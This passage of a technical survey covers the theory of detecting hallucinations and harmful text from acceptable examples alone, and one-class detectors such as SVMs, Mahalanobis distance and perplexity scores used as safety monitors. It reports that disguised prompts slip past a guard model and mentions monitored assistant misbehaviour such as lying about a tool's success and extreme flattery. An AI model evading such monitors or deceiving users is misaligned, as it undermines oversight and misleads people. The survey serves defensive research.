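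In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which the learner can succeed. Each candidate L must have a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from L that is not fully contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of L. The learner then names the first candidate that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. It never names a candidate that contains all of K plus other strings, because that candidate's tell-tale includes at least one string outside K, which the adversary will never show.

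The collection of candidates made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on meets the condition. The tell-tale for the multiples of *i* is the number *i* alone, since any candidate that contains *i* contains all its multiples. If K is the multiples of 6, the adversary can delay by showing 30, 18 and 12, but it has to show 6 eventually. From then on, a learner that guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen is correct.

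### Detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues adapted Gold's game to test detectors in a 2025 paper on hallucinations (plausible falsehoods produced by a language model). K is now the set of correct statements, and G is the set of everything the model can output. The detector sees only correct statements as examples, but it can check whether any string belongs to G or to any candidate. After each example, it gives a verdict on whether G contains anything outside K. The detector succeeds if its verdicts are all right from some point on, for every K on the list, every order of examples and every possible G.

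A learner that sees only correct statements can detect a model's errors exactly when the list of candidates for K, the set of all correct statements, can be identified in the limit. One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. The detector passes each correct statement to the identifier and takes its current guess at K. At step *t* it searches the first *t* strings for one that the model can output and the guess excludes. Once the identifier has settled on K, the search finds only real errors, and if any exist, it finds one after finitely many steps.

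The other half turns a detector into an identifier by testing the candidates as though they were language models. At step *t*, the learner runs a copy of the detector on each of the first *t* candidates that contains every example so far, and names the first one in which the detector finds no errors. A candidate ahead of K that lacks some string in K is eliminated when the adversary shows that string. A candidate that contains all of K and something else is never eliminated this way, but when treated as a model it outputs falsehoods, so the detector must eventually report errors. K is then the first candidate to pass both tests, and the learner names it.

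Detection is equivalent to identification, even though a detector gives one yes-or-no answer and an identifier has to determine the whole truth. This is because the detector must work for every conceivable model, including one whose outputs are exactly some wrong candidate for the truth.

Here is a case where both tasks are impossible. The candidate truths are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers, and the model outputs every natural number. If the truth is all the natural numbers, the model makes no errors. If the truth is {1, …, *n*}, everything it outputs above *n* is wrong. The adversary counts upwards until the detector's verdict is "no errors", repeats the last number until the verdict is "errors", and then resumes counting. With a detector that gives way at 3 and again at 7, the game runs like this:

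| Numbers shown | The truth, if the adversary went on this way | Correct verdict in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | All natural numbers | No errors |
| 3, 3, 3, … | {1, 2, 3} | Errors |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | All natural numbers | No errors |
| 7, 7, 7, … | {1, …, 7} | Errors |

If the detector stops reversing its verdict at some stage, the adversary continues with that stage and the detector stays wrong forever. If the detector keeps reversing, every number eventually appears, so the truth is all the natural numbers and the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often. Angluin's condition fails here because any finite set of numbers fits inside some {1, …, *n*}, so the natural numbers have no tell-tale. If the set of all natural numbers is removed from the candidates, the detector can always report errors and be right.

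Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection would be easier if the detector only had to report when the share of errors exceeds a threshold. That would not help in this case, because the model is either right about everything or wrong about all but *n* of its infinitely many outputs.

Labelled examples make detection possible for every countable collection, provided the adversary must eventually show every string, correct or not, with the right label. Karbasi and colleagues' detector reports "no errors" until it sees a string labelled "wrong" that the model can output, and reports "errors" from then on. For example, if the correct strings are 1, 2 and 3 but the model can also output 4, the detector will report "errors" once 4 appears with the label "wrong".

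They take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. I think that claims more than the proof shows, because the detector is a blacklist. It never uses the candidates and flags an error only after someone has labelled that exact error, whereas people want feedback to help with mistakes nobody has labelled yet.

### Generating correct statements is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the task. From some point on, the learner must output only strings in K that the adversary has not yet shown. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification, and therefore detection, is impossible.

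The counting case shows the difference once we make every candidate infinite by adding all the negative whole numbers to it. The list of candidates now starts with A∞, all whole numbers except zero, followed by A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, where Aₙ contains the negative whole numbers and 1 to *n*. For a model that outputs all of A∞, the adversary can still make any detector reverse its answer endlessly while mixing negative numbers into the examples. But a learner that outputs unseen negative numbers is never wrong, because every candidate contains all of them.

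Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm finds a safe region like this without being told where it is. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a simpler strategy that can fail, in which the learner generates from the first candidate until an example rules it out, then moves to the next. Here the first candidate is A∞, which no example rules out, so if K is A₅, the learner may keep outputting 6 forever.

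The actual algorithm looks for critical candidates, which contain every example so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also does. It generates from the last critical candidate among the first *t*. Suppose the largest number seen is 5 and A₅ is already under consideration. A₁ to A₄ are out, A₅ is critical because it lies inside A∞, and A₆ is not critical because it doesn't lie inside A₅. The learner therefore generates from A₅, which is safe whether K is A₅, A₉ or A∞. In general, K itself becomes critical after finitely many steps, and any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K. (No algorithm can compare two infinite sets in full, so this one compares candidates on the first *m* strings and raises *m* until it finds something new to output.)

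A generator can stay well inside K, but a detector has to classify whatever the model outputs, including strings near the boundary. A detector that accepted only strings in the generator's safe region would catch errors but would also raise false alarms, such as flagging 6 when K is A₉. The closure rule for learning from acceptable examples has much the same tradeoff.

### Allowing some errors

To avoid errors, the generator may leave out most of the target K. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies how much of the target a learner can cover when the adversary never reveals some of it. This setting is closer to real training, since no corpus contains every truth. If the adversary reveals a tenth of the target, the best known guarantee for a learner that eventually stops making errors is to cover a twentieth of it.

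Strauss and colleagues let the learner keep making errors forever, as long as the fraction of its outputs that are errors shrinks to zero. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 10 errors in its first 1,024 outputs and 20 in its first 1,048,576. Allowing such errors makes the most difference when the adversary reveals almost nothing. Coverage can then approach 100%, whereas the coverage guaranteed without these errors approaches zero. The learner covers more of the truth this way, but it still gets no feedback, so it doesn't find out which of its guesses were false.

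Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that a positive error rate is unavoidable for some collections. For every rate β above zero, there is a collection for which the lowest error rate a learner can achieve is β. For one collection, every algorithm has some target for which it never produces a correct string. All these collections are uncountable. The sets of statements that programs can check form a countable collection, because there are only countably many programs. For that collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

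### True but harmful

Undesirable text can be true, as with accurate instructions for making a weapon. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, therefore use two languages, a true language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. The adversary shows the learner strings from both, labelled by language. The learner must output new strings that are in K but not in H, or a special symbol if there are only finitely many such strings.

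They first show that the learner can't always identify the safe part of K. In their construction, K contains every integer, and the even numbers from zero upwards are harmful. The negative numbers might all be safe, so the learner must eventually conclude that they are. The adversary then labels −1 harmful. When the learner concludes that everything below −1 is safe, the adversary labels −2 harmful, and so on. If this never stops, all the negative numbers are harmful and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

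Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the difficulty to incomplete negative examples, since some strings may belong to neither language. Their construction points to a different cause. Every harmful number eventually gets its label, but no label can show that a number is safe, because a member of K may still turn out to be in H. In the version of the game where Karbasi and colleagues' detector succeeds, each label permanently establishes its string's status.

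They also prove that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Given a safe generator, a learner can compare two candidates by treating one as true and the other as harmful. If there is nothing safe to output, the candidate treated as true is contained in the other. The learner can use such comparisons to put smaller candidates before larger ones, an ordering it lacked in Gold's game.

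The task becomes possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can then assume a small K and a large H, and generate strings that are in K but not in H. The condition is reasonable for many practical definitions of harm, because a model that is banned from writing weapons instructions can still write about plenty of other things. But a large H also excludes harmless text, so the guarantee covers only what the learner writes. It doesn't ensure that the learner would classify other people's text correctly.

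### What the limit leaves out

Real training text does not come from an adversary who withholds numbers above 3 to fool a detector. If examples were drawn at random, and numbers above 3 would appear in half of the draws if they were true, the probability of seeing none in 100 draws would be about 10⁻³⁰. Their absence would then be strong evidence that they were false. However, this inference requires some idea of how often true statements appear, and many true statements have never been written down.

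Real text also contains errors, which make the problem harder. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers candidates that each accept every string but one. If all the examples are correct, the learner can identify the right candidate by always guessing the one whose excluded string is the earliest, in a fixed ordering, that it has not yet seen. If even one example may be wrong, an adversary can show the learner every string, including the excluded one. That sequence fits all the candidates equally well, so no learner can reliably identify the right one.

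Li and colleagues found that a weak kind of negative information makes learning possible in this case. Each example is a pair of strings, one correct and one wrong, without labels showing which is which. Every valid pair must contain the excluded string, so the learner can find it by counting how many pairs omit each string, even if finitely many pairs are corrupted. But pairs can also be less informative than correct examples alone. If the candidates are two disjoint infinite sets, one correct example identifies the right set, whereas no number of pairs with one member from each set can distinguish them.

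The impossibility theorem also does not strictly apply when G, the set of the model's possible outputs, is finite, as it is for any model with a cap on answer length. A detector can then report that G contains errors until every output in G has appeared among the correct statements, which never happens if any of those outputs is wrong. But this is the memorising rule that succeeds in Fang and colleagues' finite case, and it is just as useless for text.

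A guarantee of generation "in the limit" may also never take effect in practice. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite work showing that even simple classes of formal languages may require more examples than any computable bound.

The learner in Gold's game has only the list of candidates and the examples. A detector built on an ordinary pretrained model starts with much more information, including text in which people point out and correct mistakes. The impossibility results are most relevant to a system with no negative examples in either its pretraining or its detector's training. Even for such a system, they rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible truth. The system could still perform well on the truths that arise in practice.

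### The Is-It-Valid bound

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary with random samples and the limit with an error rate. The paper divides a finite set of plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training data come from a distribution *p* over valid strings only, and pretraining produces a model with distribution *p̂*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* assigns to E.

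They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half the test cases are valid strings drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The classifier is the model itself, which accepts a string *x* when *p̂*(*x*) > 1/|E|. If err_iiv is its share of wrong classifications, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the probabilities that *p̂* and *p* give to the set of accepted strings.

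Because the two kinds of test case are equally common, 2·err_iiv equals the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid cases that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors with probability at least equal to the first share. The second share differs by at most δ from the model's probability of generating a rejected string. The rejected strings are all errors except for some valid ones, whose combined probability is at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up proves the bound.

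Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid text is in some sense harder than classifying it. The apparent conflict with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result comes from a difference in the tasks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may produce only a small, safe part of the language, whereas a pretrained model has to match the whole distribution. A model that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities of the accepted strings would reduce the training loss. Later training can worsen calibration, so the bound does not necessarily mean that a finished chatbot must make errors.

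The bound can be rearranged to show that err_iiv is at most half of err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is encouraging for detection without negative examples. If a model errs 2% of the time and the other two terms are 1% each, its own probabilities misclassify at most 2% of the test cases, although it trained only on valid text. However, the errors in the test are chosen uniformly at random, and many low-density detectors make the same assumption about undesirable inputs. The classifier accepts the falsehoods a model is most likely to produce, because the model gives them high probability.

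Birthdays follow no pattern a model can learn, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training data, a model that must name a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, because 1/365 is below the threshold. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

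For a whole collection of such facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Singletons indicate how many facts the sample has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of the result in 2024, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". With *N* training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

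singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect, a billion examples give a lower bound of about 19%, while a million give only about 8%.

Negative examples help little with facts like birthdays. One correct example rules out all 364 wrong dates for a person, but a labelled error rules out only one, and labels on other people's birthdays rule out none.

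## How do detectors built from acceptable examples alone work?

Practical detectors fit a model to the acceptable examples alone and score new text by how poorly it fits. The model may be a boundary around the examples, a measure of distance from them, or a probability distribution, and each assumes something different about where undesirable text will lie.

### Boundaries

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a simple region that a new acceptable example will fall outside with a probability of at most ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the builder picks in advance. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, maps each example *x* to a point φ(*x*) in a space with many more dimensions. The builder never has to compute φ itself, only a kernel *K*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*x*) · φ(*y*), which measures how similar two inputs are.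 A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for inputs that are far apart compared with the width *s*. For *n* examples the method then solves

minimise ½‖*w*‖² − ρ + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to *w* · φ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The solution is a flat surface that separates most of the examples from the origin with as wide a margin as possible, and ξᵢ is the penalty for leaving example *i* on the wrong side. With a Gaussian kernel, an input that resembled none of the examples would have zero similarity to all of them, just as the origin does. The origin in effect serves as the one negative example, so none need to be collected.

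To score a new input, the detector computes *w* · φ(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and flags the input if the sum is below ρ. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(ν*n*). Every training example outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so there can be at most ν*n* of them, or the weights would add up to more than 1. The cap also means that at least ν*n* examples must have nonzero weight for the total to reach 1; the examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors. With 40,000 safe prompts and ν = 0.05, at most 2,000 end up outside the boundary, and at least 2,000 help determine where it runs.

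Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the examples in a small ball instead. Their method, SVDD for short, chooses a centre *a* and a radius *R* to

minimise *R*² + *C* Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A large *C* heavily penalizes leaving examples outside, and setting *C* = 1/(ν*n*) gives ν the same meaning as before. The two methods are equivalent with a Gaussian kernel. Every φ(*x*) then has length 1, so the squared distance from the centre is a constant minus 2 Σ αᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*). An input is therefore far from the centre exactly when its weighted similarity to the examples is low.

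The width *s* matters as much as ν. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training examples are 0, 1 and 2, and ν = 1, which forces all three to have equal weight. With *s* = 1, a new input at 1 scores 0.58 and one at 4 scores 0.006. With *s* = 10, the same inputs score 0.99 and 0.91, which makes them hard to distinguish. A small width makes the boundary follow every detail of the sample, while a very large one gives a plain ball. Either way, the method assumes that undesirable inputs lie far from the acceptable ones, and the builder's choice of *s* determines what counts as far.

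### Distances

The nearest-neighbour score does not need the optimisation step. The builder stores the internal representations *h*(*x*) of the acceptable texts, and the score of a new text is the distance from its representation to the *k*-th closest stored one. Using the fifth closest, for example, instead of the closest prevents a single unusual training example from giving every text near it a low score. The method relies on undesirable text falling into gaps between acceptable examples, and the encoder determines where those gaps are.

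Ganguly and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They draw a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to hold its *k* nearest safe neighbours, and record whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. They also draw a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its *k* nearest neighbours among the other test prompts, and record whether any safe prompts fall inside it, and what share. They compute these four numbers with each of three encoders. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the twelve numbers for safe prompts, then scores the new prompt.

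They prove that, as both samples grow, the average of the last of these numbers (whether the ball around a test prompt holds any safe prompt) is highest only when the safe and test distributions match. This doesn't contradict the theorem that every score has a blind spot, because that theorem is about scores computed from one input at a time. This number also depends on the rest of the batch, which is an unlabelled sample from the unseen class. If *r* is the density of safe prompts at some point divided by the density of test prompts there, and the two samples are the same size, the chance that the ball holds a safe prompt is about 1 − exp(−*kr*). For *k* = 5, that is 99% where the densities are equal and 39% where test prompts are ten times as dense.

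The effect depends on a batch made up mostly of harmful prompts. If only one test prompt in a hundred is harmful, the overall test density is just 1.09 times the safe density even where harmful prompts are ten times as dense as safe ones. The chance is back to 99%, and the detector can learn almost nothing from this number.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the acceptable data vary in each direction and how the directions vary together:

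D(*x*) = √( (*h*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ) ).

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 10/10 = 1 and 10/1 = 10, so only the second is an outlier. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and the AUROC was 0.944 for Mahalanobis and 0.733 for ordinary distance.

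Ranking texts by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by density under a normal distribution fitted to the acceptable activations, so it relies on the usual assumption that undesirable text falls in low-density regions. The distance also gives heavy weight to directions in which acceptable text hardly varies. This weighting assumes that undesirable text differs in those directions, which the acceptable data cannot confirm.

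*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a language model by running the model on safe conversations and fitting the mean and covariance to the activations of its final hidden layer. The detector worked better with activations from a guard model than with those from an ordinary pretrained model. The guard model had been trained on labelled unsafe conversations, although not on the kinds of failure in the test. With the guard model, the mean and covariance therefore still come from safe conversations alone, but negative examples helped shape the space in which the detector measures distance.

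### Probabilities, and how they mislead

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as a detector without added components. For their perplexity score, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict both the user's and the assistant's turns in safe conversations, then flagged conversations with high average perplexity. This assumes that undesirable text is harder to predict than acceptable text.

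That assumption failed badly for the image models that assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs like those they had trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* measures the gap in bits needed to encode each picture under a model trained on CIFAR-10, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension on average, and pictures of house numbers took 2.389. With 3,072 dimensions per picture, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical house number a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. Three different types of generative model had the same fault. For one of them, the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. The paper attributes the effect partly to the data's variance, because the house numbers vary less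 and sit inside the range of the photographs, much as a narrow normal distribution sits inside a wide one.

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so a long text is almost always less probable than a short one. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works well when many tokens are unexpected, as in extreme flattery, but poorly when only a few are, as when an assistant lies about whether a software tool worked. Averaging dilutes the effect of those few tokens. Repetition also makes perplexity less reliable, because a language model soon assigns high probability to a phrase that keeps recurring, which lowers the perplexity of the whole text.

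Two repairs are in common use. One is a typicality test, which flags text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the fact that the most probable point of a distribution may be nothing like a sample from it. In a standard normal distribution with *d* dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √*d* from the mean, although the density is highest at the mean itself. Their test asks whether a batch of *M* inputs satisfies

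| (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* | ≤ ε,

where *H* is the entropy, the average value of −log *p* for the distribution. For a single input and a standard normal distribution, the left side is ½|*d* − ‖*x*‖²|. With 1,000 dimensions it is 500 at the mean, while ordinary samples typically come within about 22 of zero, so the test rejects the most probable point of all.

To run the test, the builder estimates *H* as the average of −log *p* over the training examples. The builder then draws many random batches of size *M* from acceptable data held back from training, computes the left side for each batch, and sets ε so that, say, 99% of the batches pass. A developer who suspects a whole account could pool 100 of its messages, which would shrink the ordinary fluctuation tenfold, but judging a single message means using *M* = 1. On images, the test succeeded in several cases where plain likelihood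 had failed, but its success on the same pair of data sets varied drastically from one generative model to another. The test can also miss an unseen class whose typical inputs all lie within the typical set of the acceptable class, so abuse with an ordinary amount of surprise per token will pass.

The other repair is to compare two models. The builder fine-tunes a base model on acceptable text and scores new text by

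log *p*_base(*x*) − log *p*_tuned(*x*).

A rare surname or a long sentence lowers a text's probability under both models, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. The score uses the base model as a stand-in for the unseen distribution *q*. This works if the base model's distribution is a mixture *c p* + (1 − *c*) *q* of acceptable and undesirable text. Dividing the mixture by *p* gives *c* + (1 − *c*) *q*/*p*, which increases with *q*/*p* and so ranks texts exactly as the ideal detector would. But the training data of real base models also includes a vast amount of harmless text unlike the fine-tuning set, and the ratio raises that text's score too.

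The table shows these scores for five invented texts, assuming that the fine-tuned model gives an ordinary acceptable token a probability of 1/5. "Total surprise" is −log *p* for the whole text, using natural logarithms, and the last two columns are averages per token. For every score, a higher value is more suspicious.

| Text | Token probability, fine-tuned model | Token probability, base model | Total surprise | Perplexity | Typicality gap | Model ratio |
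|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, 100 tokens | 1/5 | 1/10 | 161 | 5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Short insult, 10 tokens | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 69 | 1,000 | 5.30 | 2.30 |
| One slur 50 times over | 1/10,000, then 0.9 | 1/1,000, then 0.9 | 14 | 1.3 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary answer, but 5 of its 200 tokens are odd | 1/5; odd ones 1/10,000 | 1/10; odd ones 1/100 | 360 | 6.0 | 0.19 | −0.56 |
| Harmless text on an unfamiliar topic, 100 tokens | 1/50 | 1/50 | 391 | 50 | 2.30 | 0 |

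Total surprise rates the ordinary answer as more suspicious than the insult. Perplexity corrects this but rates the repeated slur as the most acceptable of the five texts. Typicality and the ratio both rate the slur as more suspicious than the ordinary answer. Neither helps much with the five odd tokens, which a builder can catch only by scoring short stretches of text separately. The threshold then has to rise, because a long conversation has many stretches and each could trigger a false alarm. All the scores in the table rate the harmless text on an unfamiliar topic as more suspicious than the ordinary answer.

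Ganguly and colleagues object that ratio methods need too much computation and assume that the base model covers every anomaly. The second objection is more serious for filtered models. Ordinary web text contains plenty of abuse, so pretraining on it gives the ratio negative examples even though the fine-tuning set has none. If the pretraining corpus was free of abuse, the base model may assign an insult as low a probability as the fine-tuned model does. The insult would then score about zero, like harmless text on an unfamiliar topic.

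### Unfamiliar is not the same as undesirable

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that adjusting these scores will not fix them. A distance score measures whether an input has unusual features. Another popular group of scores measures whether a classifier, trained to sort acceptable inputs into several classes, is unsure which class to choose. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution, so an input can have one without the other.

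In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks told the three apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance of its features separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had learned features that distinguish cats from trucks, and dogs resemble cats on those features. Another small classifier, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks, so a score based on uncertainty would have missed them as well. Uncertainty also causes false alarms, because many ordinary photographs show several objects and a good classifier should be unsure which one to name.

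Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. On difficult image sets, even the probe made mistakes, which the researchers consider unavoidable for any detector using the same features. That claim is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one can't. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions in the feature space. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated the two groups, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so a builder with no outliers cannot know which directions to keep.

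Larger models and broader pretraining helped, but slowly. Measuring the classifier's uncertainty about its own parameters doesn't help, although many researchers had considered it the principled approach. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the builder collects more acceptable data, but unfamiliar inputs can still occur.

They also tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, four uncertainty scores also accepted at least 95% of the pairs in a data set built from image captions. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same three answers, so the classifier may have stayed confident on them because it generalises well, which weakens the result as evidence against the scores. The scores did somewhat better on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia,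 but still accepted 83% to 88% of them.

Feng and colleagues use the detector to supplement a guard model, without treating unfamiliarity as proof of harm. They add the two scores together, so the combined monitor can flag a conversation because it resembles known misconduct or because it resembles nothing in the training data. The combination catches a few more unforeseen failures than the guard model alone, but it also raises false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. With Mahalanobis distance added, their monitor flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations in Swahili. When they added just 20 such conversations to the data used to fit the detector, the rate fell to 7.6% and average recall on the misaligned conversations stayed the same. Developers can make this kind of correction using only acceptable examples.

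The second part of the reply is that a language model has to predict all sorts of text, so its activations record far more distinctions than any one task needs. A classifier of cats and trucks, by contrast, doesn't need to represent dogs. Li and colleagues themselves say that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, especially when the pretraining data include examples similar to the outliers. That supports using distance scores on ordinary language models, but it gives much weaker support for using them on a model whose developers have filtered its corpus. Further training can also remove distinctions. Feng and colleagues found that their guard model's activations mostly lay along a single line from safe to unsafe. Some new kinds of misconduct fell on the same line, and the Mahalanobis score added less for these.

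### Setting the threshold

A builder can set the false alarm rate without undesirable examples. The builder scores a set of acceptable texts that were not used to fit the detector, then puts the threshold where only the chosen share of them scores above it. Feng and colleagues used a rate of 1% and 2,160 safe conversations, so about 21 conversations scored above the threshold. With so few, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4% by chance. At a target of 0.1%, only two conversations would score above the threshold, and the builder would need a much larger sample to place it with any confidence.

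The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to traffic like the sample. The monitor that flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations had a threshold set for 1% false alarms on English ones. The procedure doesn't measure recall, so a builder with no undesirable cases can't compute FPR@95.

The training settings are harder to choose than the threshold, because acceptable data alone always favour lenient ones. Tax and Duin (2001) point out in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* that a detector tuned only to avoid false alarms would end up accepting everything, because examples of one class support the boundary from only one side and cannot show how tightly it should fit. Ganguly and colleagues chose ν from five values between 0.01 and 0.5 by accuracy on validation data. If such data contain only safe prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts accepted, so choosing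 by accuracy also favours lenient settings.

Tax and Duin's solution is to scatter artificial outliers evenly through a ball that encloses the training set, and to choose *s* and ν to minimise

λ · (share of training examples that are support vectors) + (1 − λ) · (share of artificial outliers accepted).

The first share estimates the false alarm rate, and the second measures how much of the ball the detector accepts. The builder also has to choose λ, and they used ½.

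Tuning a detector with artificial outliers becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the acceptable data fill a cube and the artificial outliers come from a cube whose edges are 10% longer. In 10 dimensions, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume of the smaller one. In 1,024 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, it has about 10^42 times the volume, so in practice no artificial outlier would land among the acceptable data. Tax and Duin hoped a ball would fit more tightly than a cube, but they still needed 100,000 artificial outliers to tune a detector for handwritten threes in about 30 dimensions.

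### Choosing between methods

If two detectors both flag 1% of acceptable text, a builder who has only acceptable text can't tell which one catches more abuse, because that depends on how each detector handles text the builder doesn't have.

It is tempting to prefer whichever method describes the acceptable data better, but the undertrained image model that beat the true density is a warning against that. Li and colleagues give a simpler example, in which acceptable inputs follow N(0, 1), undesirable ones follow N(2, 1), and the detector flags inputs with low density under a normal distribution whose mean the builder chooses. With the correct mean of 0, the AUROC is 0.855. Moving the mean far to the left makes the model useless as a description of the data, yet it raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the detector then flags only large values, and that is where the undesirable inputs are. (A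 builder who moved the mean to the right would be equally wrong about the data and would get 0.079.)

Detection also improved as the fit got worse in a test on real features. Li and colleagues blended the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance uses on an image classifier's features with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. With each step toward the identity matrix, the fit to familiar images got worse and the detection of unfamiliar ones got better. Ordinary distance therefore worked better on those images but much worse on Ganguly and colleagues' toxic texts, and neither group could have learned this from the acceptable data alone.

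In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) show how badly a detector can fail when its builder makes a design choice without seeing any outliers. They tested a ratio score that compares a model of the training images with a second model trained on corrupted copies of them. The outliers were photographs of celebrities at various levels of brightness. The two versions below differ only in how the builder corrupted the copies.

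| How the builder spoiled the copies | AUROC, very dark outliers | AUROC, normal brightness | AUROC, very bright outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |
| Random noise | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |

A builder who tested only on dark photographs would choose blurring, and the resulting detector would rank nearly every bright outlier as more normal than the familiar images. Choi and colleagues' own score, which estimates how much a test image would change the model if it were added to the training data, stayed between 0.77 and 0.98 across the same range. This is better evidence than a single good result, but it comes from varying one property of one set of outliers, and collecting it required those outliers.

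In practice, builders use some undesirable examples to choose a detector or its settings, even if they train it on none. Feng and colleagues used labelled unsafe conversations of familiar kinds to decide how much weight to give the unfamiliarity score, and kept new kinds of failure for the test. Others adopt detectors that did well on published collections of harmful prompts.

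## How well do such detectors catch harmful prompts and misbehaving assistants?

A guard model trained on labelled harmful prompts can miss the same prompts when they are disguised in an unfamiliar way. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama Guard 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same prompts in three different ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. The main practical argument for fitting a detector to acceptable text instead is that it doesn't rely on a list of known harms, which can go out of date. Tests from 2026 show that such detectors catch many harmful prompts, but the results depend heavily on which harmless text the detector has to distinguish them from.

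### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues report some of the best results, for their neighbourhood-based detector, T3 (Trust The Typical). Its roughly 40,000 safe prompts are questions and instructions from public collections for training chatbots. In most tests, Ganguly and colleagues mixed the harmful texts from a benchmark with safe prompts they had held back from these collections.

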